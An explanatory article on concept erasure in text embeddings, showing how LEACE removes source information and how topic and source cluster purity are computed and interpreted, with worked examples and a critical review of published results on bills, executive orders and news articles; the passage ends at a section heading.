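# Cluster purity as a test of what text embeddings retain after concept erasure

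## What is concept erasure, and why remove the source from text embeddings?

A text embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Concept erasure edits finished embeddings so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen attribute, such as an author's gender, a document's language or the collection it came from. One common check is to cluster the edited embeddings and compare the clusters with labels that people have given the documents. Cluster purity, one score for this comparison, is the share of documents that carry the most common label in their cluster. The main published tests compute purity with topic labels, and it should rise once the unwanted attribute is gone.

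The need for erasure arises when a researcher wants to group documents by topic but their embeddings cluster by source. Source here means the collection a document comes from, and topic means the policy subject that a human coder assigned to it. Suppose a researcher pools summaries of congressional bills with newspaper articles to see which policy subjects the two share. She embeds every document and runs a clustering algorithm, expecting a cluster about health, another about defence and so on, but she gets clusters of bills and clusters of news. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar case, in which 5,000 bill summaries and 5,000 tweets by senators are grouped into 25 clusters. One source dominates in the clusters the paper shows.

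### From text to clusters

Most embedding models are transformers, neural networks that turn a passage into one vector for each word or word fragment. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022), which introduced the E5 family of models, averages those vectors into a single vector of fixed size. The small multilingual E5 model produces a vector of 384 numbers, whether the text is a tweet or a long article.

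An analyst compares two documents by taking the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. When both embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between them equals 2 minus twice the dot product, so a higher dot product means a shorter distance.

The usual clustering algorithm, k-means, works on those distances. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and then:

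1. The algorithm places k starting centres, often at randomly chosen documents.
2. It assigns each document to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average of the documents now assigned to it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no document changes cluster.

Neither step can increase the total squared distance between documents and their centres, so the procedure always stops. Because it may stop at a poor solution, analysts run it from several starting points and keep the best result.

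These steps don't use topic. They tend to produce whichever division most reduces the mean squared distance from documents to their cluster averages. If two sources of equal size have average embeddings a distance $\delta$ apart, dividing the documents by source lowers this mean squared distance by $\delta^2/4$. When no division by topic lowers it as much, k-means will tend to group the documents by source.

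### Why training leaves the source visible

Text embeddings carry information about a text's source partly because sources differ in wording. Bill summaries and newspapers each have their own stock vocabulary and sentence forms, and embedding models respond strongly to wording. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) paired each of several thousand texts with a rewrite that kept all the facts and a near-copy that changed one of them, such as by replacing magnesium with beryllium. An off-the-shelf embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. The test used one small model, and the rewrites averaged 574 words against 116 for the originals, so length accounts for some of the gap. The gap was smaller, but still present, among the rewrites whose length had grown least.

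The other part lies in how developers train the models. In contrastive training, the model sees a query $q$, a passage $p$ that belongs with it, and a set of passages $p_j$ that do not. With $s$ for similarity, the loss for one query is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,p)}}{e^{s(q,p)} + \sum_j e^{s(q,p_j)}}$$

Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity of the true pair relative to the other pairs. The wrong passages usually come from the same batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. *Embedding And Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (Merrick, 2024) rearranges the formula to show that the loss depends mostly on the most similar wrong passage, and that the model learns almost nothing from wrong passages that are easy to reject. Many wrong passages are easy to reject in a batch that mixes sources. For example, when a news query's wrong passages are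 bills, the model can pick out the correct news article by its style alone.

Developers therefore fill each batch from a single source. *Nomic Embed* (2024) does this to discourage "source-specific shortcuts", and *Arctic-Embed* (2024) reports a large gain in model quality from the same practice. Single-source batches help with retrieval but do not push the sources together. If every passage in a batch carries the same source component, that component adds the same amount to every dot product with the query. This amount cancels out of the fraction above, so the loss does not depend on how far apart the sources lie. Fan and colleagues offer this side effect as an explanation, especially where few training pairs cross sources, but they did not test it by training models with and without single-source batches.

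Text embeddings can carry a strong signal of a document's source. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) embedded 3,208 bill summaries, executive orders and newspaper articles with the small E5 model, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the source. The probe reached an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random document from a source above a random document from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

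### How the source enters a similarity score

Source acts here as a confounder, an influence on the measurement that the analyst does not want to measure. Fan and colleagues make this precise by writing an embedding, with the overall average subtracted, as a sum of four parts:

$$x = B_z z + B_c c + B_u u + \varepsilon$$

The vector $z$ represents the content of interest, such as topic, and $c$ represents the known confounder, here the source. The term $u$ covers unrecorded influences, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The matrices $B$ map each part to directions in the embedding space. The model assumes that the four parts have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another.

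The dot product of two documents multiplies each part of one by each part of the other, which makes sixteen terms. Two matter most:

$$x_0^\top x_1 = z_0^\top B_z^\top B_z z_1 + c_0^\top B_c^\top B_c c_1 + \dots$$

The first term measures shared topic, which is what the researcher wants to measure. The second measures shared source. For two documents from the same source, it equals the squared length of that source's offset from the overall average. It is therefore never negative, and it raises the similarity of every pair from that source by the same amount, whatever the documents are about. For a bill and a news article in a corpus with only those two sources, it is negative. The mixed terms, such as topic with source, can distort any single comparison, but they average out over many pairs under the model's assumptions.

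Source information in embeddings can make search much less accurate. In one test, Fan and colleagues used Swiss court summaries that exist in several languages, with language as the confounder. Given an Italian or German summary, the large multilingual E5 model ranked its counterpart in the other language first in 17.5% of searches. Erasing language from the embeddings raised this to 82.6%, so the original embeddings already contained the topical information needed to match the summaries.

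### LEACE

Researchers have tried to remove attributes from embeddings since at least 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed a "bias direction" from word vectors. Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that the signal could still be recovered after such edits. A stronger method, iterative nullspace projection, followed in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats. The method is slow and also removes a good deal of other information.

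In *LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated rounds of an older method with a single formula. They applied it to gender and parts of speech. To erase parts of speech from a language model's internal vectors, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions and still left the attribute partly predictable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Fan and colleagues (2025) used the formula to erase source or language from document embeddings, and Kiepura and colleagues (2026) used it as the standard for judging erasers that work without source labels.

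LEACE replaces each embedding $x$ with $Px + b$, where the matrix $P$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every document. It chooses them to solve

$$\min_{P,\,b}\; E\,\|Px + b - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Px + b,\; c) = 0$$

Here $c$ is a list with a 1 for the document's own source and a 0 for each of the others. The constraint requires every coordinate of the edited embedding to have zero covariance with every source label. Among the edits that satisfy this constraint, the solution is the one that moves the embeddings least in mean squared distance.

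Zero covariance sounds like a weak demand, but it has a concrete meaning. For coordinate $i$ and source $j$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, c_j) = \Pr(\text{source } j)\,\big(E[x_i \mid \text{source } j] - E[x_i]\big)$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when the average embedding of each source equals the overall average. Belrose and colleagues prove that this equality of means is in turn equivalent to linear guardedness, the state in which no linear predictor of the source achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess. One direction of the proof is easy to follow. A linear predictor's average output over the bills is its output at the average bill. For any convex loss (cross-entropy and squared error are both convex), replacing every document by the average of its source can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged. If all the source averages coincide, every document has been replaced by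 the same point, and a predictor that sees the same point each time can do no better than a constant. Conversely, where the averages differ, some linear predictor does beat the constant under cross-entropy loss.

The solution is

$$P = I - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W, \qquad b = \mu - P\mu, \qquad \Pi = (W\Sigma_{xc})(W\Sigma_{xc})^{+}$$

where $\mu$ is the average embedding, $\Sigma_{xc}$ is the table of covariances between coordinates and source labels, and the superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for any matrix. The product $W^{+}\Pi W$ reads from right to left:

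- $W$ whitens the embeddings. It rotates and rescales the space so that the documents vary equally in all directions and no two coordinates are correlated.
- $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a whitened embedding that lies in the directions correlated with source.
- $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening and carries that part back into the original space.

Subtracting the result from the identity matrix $I$ removes the source-related part and leaves the rest, and $b$ keeps the overall average unchanged. With $k$ sources, the edit removes at most $k - 1$ dimensions, so for bills, orders and news it removes at most two out of 384. An analyst needs source labels to fit $P$ and $b$, but can then apply them to documents whose source is unknown.

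In the four-part decomposition, the edit deletes every term that contains $c$. It keeps unrecorded influences and topic, but the topic term changes from $B_z z$ to $PB_z z$. Fan and colleagues point out that the two may differ, which could itself introduce a bias.

### A worked case with two sources and two topics

A small example, adapted from an appendix to Belrose and colleagues, lets one follow the arithmetic. Take four documents, a bill and an article on health and a bill and an article on defence. Let $t$ be +1 for health and −1 for defence, and let $s$ be +1 for bills and −1 for articles. Each combination occurs once, so topic and source have no association. The embedding has two coordinates, $t$ and $t + 3s$. (The original example has $t + s$; the larger weight makes source outweigh topic, as in the researcher's collection. The vectors do not have length 1, which keeps the numbers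 whole.)

| Document | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Health bill | (1, 4) | (1, 1) |
| Health article | (1, −2) | (1, 1) |
| Defence bill | (−1, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| Defence article | (−1, −4) | (−1, −1) |

Before erasure, the health bill has a dot product of −7 with the health article and +7 with the defence bill. By this measure, it is far more similar to a bill on a different topic than to an article on the same topic. With k = 2, grouping the documents by source gives a total squared distance of 8, while grouping them by topic gives 36, so k-means groups them by source.

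The average bill is (0, 3) and the average article (0, −3). The other quantities in the formula are

$$\Sigma_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma_{xc} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{which give} \quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = 0$$

with the source coded as the single number $s$. LEACE keeps the first coordinate and overwrites the second with a copy of the first. Both source averages are now (0, 0). The health bill has a dot product of 2 with the health article and −2 with the defence bill, and k-means with k = 2 separates the topics perfectly.

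Setting the second coordinate to zero would have erased the source just as well, but it would also have removed the part of that coordinate that reflected topic. LEACE reconstructs that part from the first coordinate, so its mean squared change is 9 rather than 10 (1 rather than 2 with the original weights). The constraint fixes which directions $P$ must remove but not the documents' new positions, and the whitening keeps those positions close to the original embeddings.

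The example favors LEACE because it has no noise and its topic and source directions are clearly different, at 45 degrees to each other. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that any linear edit that removes one such direction and preserves the other exactly must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them. This factor is 1.4 in the example, 2.3 at $\rho = 0.9$ and 7.1 at $\rho = 0.99$, and the stretching applies to noise as well. A separate difficulty arises when topic and source are associated, because making the source averages equal then removes some topic information too.

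### What the guarantee covers

The theorem covers only the expected loss of linear predictors. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so in odd cases a linear rule can still classify accurately. Suppose nine bills in ten score +1 on some coordinate and the tenth scores −9, while every article scores 0. Both sources average 0, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced collection correctly. Nonlinear predictors can also use differences that linear ones cannot. For example, one source might form a tight ball and another a ring around it with the same centre, so that distance from the centre reveals the source. Belrose and colleagues do not claim to stop such predictors, and they conjecture that no practical edit could stop all of them without damaging the embeddings. Nonlinear probes do recover a good deal of information after LEACE.

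The guarantee is exact only for the documents used to fit the eraser. Kiepura and colleagues fitted LEACE on half of their policy documents and tested it on both halves. On the fitting half, the covariance with source fell to a few millionths of its former size, which is rounding error. On the held-out half, a fresh linear probe still reached an AUC of 0.658, far below 1.000 but well above chance. This is likely because averages computed from about 1,600 documents differ slightly from those of another 1,600, and across 384 coordinates these differences add up to enough for a probe to detect the source. In their main experiments, Fan and colleagues applied each eraser to the same documents they had fitted it on, so their scores describe the favourable case. Very small sources are probably even harder to erase. In a set of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful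 of articles each, erasing the outlet did not improve retrieval.

The least-change objective also doesn't specifically protect topic, because it counts every unit of squared distance equally, whether or not the movement affects topic. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes SPLICE, an extension of LEACE that also requires the edit to leave the covariance between the embeddings and a chosen task label unchanged. For the researcher with her bills and articles, that label would be topic. She would then need topic labels before she could cluster, and if she had them for the whole collection, she would have little reason to cluster it. With plain LEACE, she has to measure afterwards whether the topics survived.

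## How is cluster purity computed, and what should it do after erasure?

To compute purity, the analyst counts the documents that carry the most common label in each cluster, adds up these counts and divides by the number of documents:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_j\, n_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of documents, $k$ is the number of clusters, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of documents in cluster $i$ with label $j$. The usual reference is the textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* by Manning, Raghavan and Schütze (2008), whose section *Evaluation of clustering* is on Stanford NLP's website. Its example has 17 points in three clusters. The most common label in each cluster covers 5, 4 and 3 points respectively, so purity is (5 + 4 + 3)/17, or 0.71.

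Strehl (2002) gives two other ways to read the formula in *External (model-free, semi-supervised) Quality*. If the analyst guesses that every document has the most common label in its cluster, purity is the share of correct guesses. It is also the average purity of the individual clusters, weighted by their size. Analysts can also average without the weights, as *Document Clustering Evaluation* (2012) points out, but the result can differ widely. Suppose there are 50 documents on health and 50 on defence, and one cluster holds a single health document while another holds the remaining 99. Weighted purity is 0.51, barely better than no clustering, while the unweighted average is 0.75. Kiepura and colleagues use the weighted version, as does the rest of this account.

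Purity comes from research on document clustering. *V-Measure* (Rosenberg and Hirschberg, 2007) credits it to *Criterion Functions for Document Clustering* (Zhao and Karypis, 2001), a technical report that compared clustering methods on 15 collections. In document clustering, the labels are the categories that a good clustering should recover, so a higher score is better. Erasure research adopted both the measure and this convention.

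Purity treats the labels as correct, but topic labels are partly a matter of judgement. A bill on hospitals for veterans could reasonably count as health or defence, yet each document in the policy collection has only one topic label. A sensible clustering can therefore score well below 1. Source labels are more clear-cut, since whether a document is a congressional bill summary is a matter of fact.

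### Topic purity and source purity

A clustering can be scored for topic purity, using the topic labels, and for source purity, using the source labels. Both scores use the same formula, but they should move in different directions after source information is successfully erased.

Topic purity should rise or hold steady after erasure. Once the sources have the same average embedding, k-means no longer splits documents by the gap between those averages and instead divides them along the large differences that remain. If those are differences of topic, topic purity rises. It may hold steady if source had little effect on the original clusters, or if another difference, such as document length, takes its place. A clear fall would suggest that erasure had damaged the topic signal.

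After erasure, source purity should fall towards the larger source's share of the collection. If clusters form without regard to source and are large enough that chance imbalances are small, each has roughly the same mix of sources as the whole collection, so the most common source in each cluster is also the most common overall.

These expectations reverse when topic is the erased concept. Topic purity should then fall, and source purity should rise or hold steady. A rise in purity after erasure can therefore indicate success or failure, depending on which labels the analyst used and which concept she erased.

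The purity scores in Fan et al. and Kiepura et al. measure topic purity after source erasure, so higher is better. Kiepura et al. use probes to test how much source information remains. Fan et al. instead plot four randomly chosen clusters of bills and tweets, and the two sources are more evenly balanced in those clusters after erasure.

### An example with twelve documents

Suppose a collection has six news articles and six bills. Each source has two documents on health (H), two on defence (D) and two on education (E). The analyst runs k-means with k = 3 before and after erasing the source, and gets these clusters:

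| Stage | Cluster | Most common topic | Most common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | News H, H, D, D | 2 | 4 |
| Before | Bills H, H, E, E | 2 | 4 |
| Before | News E, E; bills D, D | 2 | 2 |
| After | News H, H; bills H, H | 4 | 2 |
| After | News D, D; bills D, E | 3 | 2 |
| After | News E, E; bills E, D | 3 | 2 |

Before erasure, the topic counts add up to 6 and the source counts to 10. Topic purity is 6/12, or 0.50, and source purity is 10/12, or 0.83. After erasure the totals swap, so topic purity is 0.83 and source purity is 0.50.

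Every cluster in the "before" rows has a tie for the most common topic. Ties don't affect the score, because the formula uses only the largest count.

### The lowest possible score

Purity can never be lower than the largest label's share of the collection. In any cluster, the most common source has at least as many texts as news does. Adding these largest counts over all clusters therefore gives at least the total number of news articles. The same argument works for any label, and the most common label gives the highest minimum.

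In the example, each topic has four of the twelve documents and each source has six, so the lowest possible purity is 0.33 for topic and 0.50 for source. Source purity after erasure is 0.50, which is the minimum. The Stanford NLP chapter gives the lower bound as 0. Purity is always above 0 in any real collection, but it can come close to 0 when there are many labels and none is common.

The lowest possible purity varies between collections. The policy collection that Kiepura and colleagues built has 1,301 bill summaries, 598 executive orders and 1,309 newspaper articles, so source purity cannot fall below 0.41. They kept at most 64 documents per topic from each source, so no topic has more than 192 of the 3,208 documents, and the minimum topic purity is at most 0.06. A score of 0.41 is therefore the minimum for source but several times the minimum for topic. The source minimum would be 0.50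 with only the bills and articles, and 0.69 with only the bills and orders.

The chance level, the score to expect when clusters are unrelated to the labels, is usually above the floor, because random clusters have uneven mixes of labels and purity counts the most common label in each one. If the analyst dealt the twelve documents at random into three clusters of four, topic purity would average 0.55 and source purity 0.65. The topic purity of 0.50 before erasure is therefore slightly below chance. It is also the lowest possible score for clusters of four, because with three topics at least two of the four documents must share a topic. The gap between the floor and the chance level depends on cluster size, and therefore on k.

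### What the score leaves out

Purity measures what Rosenberg and Hirschberg call homogeneity, which means that each cluster contains only one class. It does not measure completeness, which means that all of a class's documents are in the same cluster. Suppose the analyst divides the twelve documents into six pairs, each with one topic and one source: news on health, bills on health, news on defence and so on. Topic purity is 1, the maximum, but so is source purity. Because no cluster contains both news and bills, the clusters would not show a researcher which subjects bills and newspapers share.

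Purity also ignores which labels a cluster contains besides its most common one. Rosenberg and Hirschberg illustrate the problem with two clusterings in which three of the five members of every cluster belong to the same class. The remaining two members come from different classes in the first clustering and from the same class in the second. Purity is 0.60 for both, but V-measure, the entropy-based score they propose, rises from 0.14 for the first to 0.39 for the second, whose clusters each contain fewer classes.

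Source purity can miss large differences between clusters when the sources differ in size. Suppose that one cluster holds all 598 orders and 598 of the 1,301 bills, while the other holds the remaining 703 bills. Orders make up half of the first cluster and none of the second, but bills are at least tied for the largest source in both. The largest counts therefore add up to 1,301, and source purity is at its floor of 0.69. In a collection with two sources, purity stays at the floor as long as the larger source makes up at least half of every cluster.

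A small topic can disappear from the score in a similar way. If its documents are spread so thinly that it is not the most common topic in any cluster, they add nothing to topic purity, whichever clusters they are in. Because the topic is small, this lowers the total only slightly.

### Dominant structure and available information

Embeddings affect purity only through the clusters they produce. Purity therefore reflects only differences between documents that are large enough to determine the clusters, and it can miss other information the embeddings contain.

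K-means minimises the total squared distance from documents to their cluster centres. Zhao and Karypis show that this total can also be written in terms of the squared distances between pairs of documents in the same cluster. Each coordinate adds its squared difference to those distances, so a difference of 3 counts nine times as much as a difference of 1. A linear probe instead gives each coordinate its own weight, and with a large enough weight it can use a very small difference, if the noise is even smaller.

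In the four-document example from the previous section, the embedding is $(t,\; t + 3s)$ for topic $t$ and source $s$. With k = 2, source purity is 1 and topic purity is 0.5, and LEACE reverses the two scores. Shrinking the source term instead of erasing it, so that the embedding becomes $(t,\; t + 0.1s)$, produces the same purity scores as LEACE. Grouping by source still leaves a total squared distance of 8, but grouping by topic now leaves only 0.04, so k-means groups by topic. However, a linear rule can still identify the source of every document, because subtracting the first coordinate from the second gives +0.1 for every bill and −0.1 for every article.

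Real embeddings show the same pattern without erasure. Kiepura and colleagues embedded 7,506 summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources (LexisNexis, Oyez and Wikipedia) with two models, the small multilingual E5 and MiniLM. A linear probe recovered the source almost perfectly from both, with an AUC of 0.999 for E5 and 0.986 for MiniLM. But the k-means clusters matched the sources much more closely for E5 than for MiniLM. Their adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement that averages zero at chance, was 0.74 for E5 and 0.08 for MiniLM.

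The difference seems to come from where the source signal lies in each model's embeddings. For E5, the two directions in which the embeddings vary most captured 87% of the space that separates the sources, compared with 27% for MiniLM. MiniLM embeddings encode the source nearly as reliably, but mostly in directions that contribute less to distances. Their source purity would probably start near its floor, at least with the small numbers of clusters used in this test, and could fall only slightly however well an eraser worked.

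Erasure also tends to improve search more when one direction dominates the embeddings. Across their court and news collections, Fan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the share of variance in the most variable direction and the percentage improvement in retrieval after LEACE. They suggest that this direction often corresponds to source or language, as it did almost exactly for German and French court summaries. Search and k-means both rely on distances, so erasure may also raise topic purity a lot where the source dominated distances, but only slightly where its effect was faint.

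## What did the tests on news articles and bills find?

The main published test of topic purity after source erasure uses documents on American politics. Fan and colleagues clustered four combinations of newspaper articles, congressional bill summaries and executive orders, before and after erasing the source from their embeddings, using ten embedding models. Topic purity rose in all forty comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.192.

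### The documents and their labels

The documents come from the Comparative Agendas Project, a network of research teams that code policy documents by subject so that political scientists can compare agendas across countries and decades. The network's coding manual, *CAP Topics*, lists 220 subtopics under 21 major topics, such as health, defence and education.

The bill summaries and executive orders carry labels from the network's US branch, the Policy Agendas Project. The newspaper articles come instead from a Pennsylvania collection with 67,963 entries for 1979 to 2015. Its coders worked from abstracts of the articles and used their own adaptation of the topic scheme. Temple University led the six universities that built the wider Pennsylvania database on the model of the national project, as McLaughlin, Wolfgang and colleagues describe in *The Pennsylvania Policy Database Project* (2021).

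Fan and colleagues tested each pair of sources and then all three together. The settings have 1,902 documents (bills and orders), 1,907 (orders and news), 2,613 (bills and news) and 3,211 (all three), which implies 1,304 bills, 598 orders and 1,309 articles. The set that Kiepura and colleagues rebuilt has almost the same numbers, so the original sample probably had the same cap of 64 documents per topic from each source. With 21 topics, the cap allows 1,344 documents per source. The bills and the articles both come close to that, so most topics must have about as many bills as articles. This balance helps erasure, because a document's source then does little to predict its topic, and removing information about the source removes little about the topic. The orders are less balanced, and the rebuilt set has none on the topic of culture.

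### The procedure and the scores

For each setting and model, Fan and colleagues embedded the documents, fitted LEACE to the embeddings and their source labels, and applied it to the same embeddings. They ran k-means on both the original and the edited embeddings, with k = 21 to match the number of topics in the scheme. They used the topic labels only to score the clusters, with topic purity and the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

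The smallest of the ten models, MiniLM, has 22.7 million parameters and produces 384 numbers per document. The largest, E5-large, has 560 million parameters and produces 1,024. The three E5 models and Nomic-v2 are multilingual. Each cell below gives topic purity before and after source erasure.

| Model | Bills and news | Orders and news | Bills and orders | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.391 → 0.448 | 0.269 → 0.411 |
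| GIST-small | 0.380 → 0.549 | 0.421 → 0.515 | 0.422 → 0.513 | 0.330 → 0.483 |
| E5-small | 0.260 → 0.414 | 0.289 → 0.290 | 0.319 → 0.422 | 0.237 → 0.356 |
| MPNet | 0.365 → 0.504 | 0.377 → 0.444 | 0.461 → 0.493 | 0.334 → 0.481 |
| GIST-base | 0.373 → 0.534 | 0.380 → 0.534 | 0.425 → 0.498 | 0.320 → 0.470 |
| E5-base | 0.240 → 0.375 | 0.252 → 0.297 | 0.328 → 0.407 | 0.212 → 0.346 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.324 → 0.463 | 0.331 → 0.353 | 0.386 → 0.442 | 0.249 → 0.411 |
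| MXB-large | 0.328 → 0.493 | 0.332 → 0.524 | 0.420 → 0.487 | 0.299 → 0.410 |
| GIST-large | 0.361 → 0.492 | 0.375 → 0.471 | 0.418 → 0.495 | 0.294 → 0.434 |
| E5-large | 0.224 → 0.373 | 0.273 → 0.283 | 0.327 → 0.366 | 0.211 → 0.297 |

Randomly assigning the bills and articles to 21 equal clusters would give a topic purity of about 0.09. Even the unedited embeddings score well above that.

The clearest result is for bills and news, where cluster purity rose by between 0.131 and 0.169 for every model. For GIST-small, this meant that about 440 more of the 2,613 documents ended up in a cluster where their own topic was the most common. The gain for bills and news also held when Fan and colleagues varied the number of clusters.

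Bills and orders started higher than bills and news, with an average of 0.390 across the ten models against 0.320, and gained about half as much. A likely reason is that bills and orders are both official texts with similar legal vocabulary, so the difference between sources distorted their original clusters less. After erasure the two settings are almost level, at 0.457 and 0.470, which would be expected if the gap between sources had caused most of the initial difference.

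The choice of model matters about as much as erasure does. GIST-small scored 0.380 on bills and news without erasure, slightly more than E5-large scored after erasure. Larger models had no advantage, since GIST-small, the second smallest of the ten, had the highest final purity in three of the four settings, while E5-large had the lowest in all four.

ARI also rose in every comparison. It is based on how often the clusters and the topic labels agree on whether two documents belong together. For bills and news, the gains ranged from 0.104 for E5-large to 0.157 for GIST-small, whose ARI rose from 0.171 to 0.328.

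In the preprint's results for all three sources combined, the ARI entries for E5-base and GIST-base look like copying errors. E5-base has 0.130 before erasure and 0.173 after, exactly the same as its scores for bills and orders, although its purity is far lower with three sources. GIST-base has 0.054 and 0.147, while MPNet and GIST-small, whose purity is nearly the same as GIST-base's, both have about 0.13 and 0.26. The GIST-base figures would fit E5-base well, so they may have been entered in the wrong row. The purity scores show no similar problem.

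### The weak results for orders and news

On orders and news, MXB-large had the largest gain in the table, 0.192, and E5-small had the smallest, rising from 0.289 to 0.290, a difference of about two documents in 1,907. The four multilingual models had the four smallest gains in this setting. But multilingual models had the largest gains in two other settings, E5-small on bills and orders and Nomic-v2 on all three sources.

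Fan and colleagues suggest that the source signal may be less distinct for this pair. That would explain a small gain, but it doesn't fit the low scores well. If source had little influence on the original clusters, purity should have started near the level these models reach elsewhere. After erasure, E5-small reached 0.414 and 0.422 in the other two pairings but stayed at 0.290 here. The topics here are not especially hard to separate either, since GIST-base and MXB-large both passed 0.52.

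Some other large difference between the documents, such as a difference in spread, may be holding the scores down. LEACE gives executive orders and articles the same average embedding, but the orders follow a fixed legal form and may still lie much closer together than the articles do. K-means could then keep many of the orders in clusters of their own. Source purity would help test this, because it would stay high after erasure if the orders still clustered together.

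Fan and colleagues don't report source purity for any of these settings, and they didn't train probes to test whether the source was still recoverable. They also give only one score per cell, with no repeated runs or held-out documents. The lack of repeated runs and held-out documents matters little for the large gains. When Kiepura and colleagues repeated the three-source test with E5-small on held-out documents, purity rose from 0.242 to 0.352, close to the original result, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 across five random splits. With that much variation, the gains of 0.001 for E5-small and 0.010 for E5-large on orders and news could easily be due to chance.

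### What is still mixed at 0.55

Even in the best case, GIST-small on bills and news, 45% of documents are in a cluster where another topic is more common than their own. Some of this comes from disagreement about the labels. The Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* describes training coders until they match earlier coders on about 95% of major topics and 75% of subtopics. For most datasets, two people code each entry and a third settles disagreements. If 5% of the labels were arbitrary, a perfect clustering by topic would still have a purity of only about 0.95, so disagreement at that level would explain roughly a ninth of the 45%. However, the 95% figure is a training standard for the national project, and the Pennsylvania coders may have done better or worse.

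Overlap between topics probably matters more, and it can exist even when coders agree closely, because they may all be following a rule that separates texts that read alike. The Policy Agendas Project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics* (2019) tells coders to choose the main policy area over the group a policy serves or the instrument it uses. A document on mental health care for veterans goes under mental illness, not veterans' affairs, and one on the tax deduction for mortgages goes under consumer mortgages, not taxation. In both cases the two codes belong to different major topics. An embedding of the mortgage document will also reflect its tax language, so k-means may reasonably group it with other tax bills, which purity counts as an error.

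The same label may also cover somewhat different material in different sources. Researchers designed the original scheme for congressional hearings. The *NYT Front Page Policy Agendas Codebook Updated with new CAP Codes* sets out the extra rules a team had to write to apply the scheme to the front page of the *New York Times*. The Pennsylvania team made its own adaptation. If coders of news and coders of bills separate two topics differently, no erasure of the source will make their labels consistent.

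K-means may also lower purity by splitting a broad topic between two clusters. Major topics have about ten subtopics on average, and health, for instance, ranges from insurance to mental illness. Because there are only 21 clusters for 21 topics, splitting one topic leaves another without a cluster in which it is the most common. If all topics were equally common, each topic left out would lower the purity of an otherwise perfect clustering by 0.048, and nine would lower it to 0.57.

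The embeddings have limits as well. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues, 2026) found embeddings 19 to 26 points less reliable than human experts on Danish policy issues, and the weakness carried over to clustering. The differences between models in the table also suggest limits in the embeddings, since all ten models were tested on the same documents and labels. GIST-small scored 0.176 higher than E5-large on bills and news, so at least that much of E5-large's shortfall can't come from the coders.

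It is not clear how much each of these causes contributes. Fan and colleagues don't report the purity of each source clustered alone, with its own topic labels, which would be a useful comparison. Source cannot affect those clusters, so their purity would show roughly how well a model can separate these topics without its influence.

### Bills and tweets

Fan and colleagues show source mixing directly only in their opening illustration, where four randomly chosen clusters out of 25 have a more even balance of bills and tweets after erasure. A sample of the mixed items is about immigration, so the texts seem to have clustered by subject.

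With equal numbers of bills and tweets, source purity cannot fall below 0.50, and the balanced clusters would be near that minimum. Choosing four clusters at random guards against picking only the best examples, but the other 21 are unknown, and some could still be almost all bills or almost all tweets. Topic purity cannot be measured because the tweets have no topic labels, so the immigration sample is the only evidence that the mixed clusters make sense.

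The two sources also differ in date. Kiepura and colleagues report that, in the data released with the paper, the bills come from the Congresses that sat between 2007 and early 2017, and the tweets run from June 2017 to January 2019. LEACE removes the average difference between the two groups whatever its cause, so part of what it removed here may be a change in what politicians were discussing rather than the difference between a bill and a tweet.

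### Effects on other texts

Erasure could have improved the clusters of bills and articles while also removing other information from the embeddings. To check, Fan and colleagues tested two models, MiniLM and an English version of E5-base, on unrelated benchmarks after applying the erasers they had fitted on bills and news. The benchmarks included five legal search tasks, three news search tasks and eight tests of whether similarity scores match human ratings. No score changed by more than 0.010, on scales where 1 is perfect.

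This is good evidence that an analyst can safely leave the erasers in place when reusing the embeddings, but weaker evidence that the erasers preserve topic information in the bills and articles themselves. With two sources, LEACE removes one of several hundred dimensions, and the texts in a legal search task may hardly differ along that dimension.

For comparison, Fan and colleagues removed the most variable direction in the embeddings instead of using LEACE. Scores on the legal tasks collapsed. On a task about corporate lobbying, MiniLM's score fell from 0.864 to 0.012, which is close to returning documents at random. It would be surprising if retrieval depended so heavily on one direction, and Kiepura and colleagues found only small effects when they applied similar edits to the same five tasks. The collapse may therefore reflect how Fan and colleagues carried out the comparison, so it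 is weak evidence for LEACE.

### When there are too many sources

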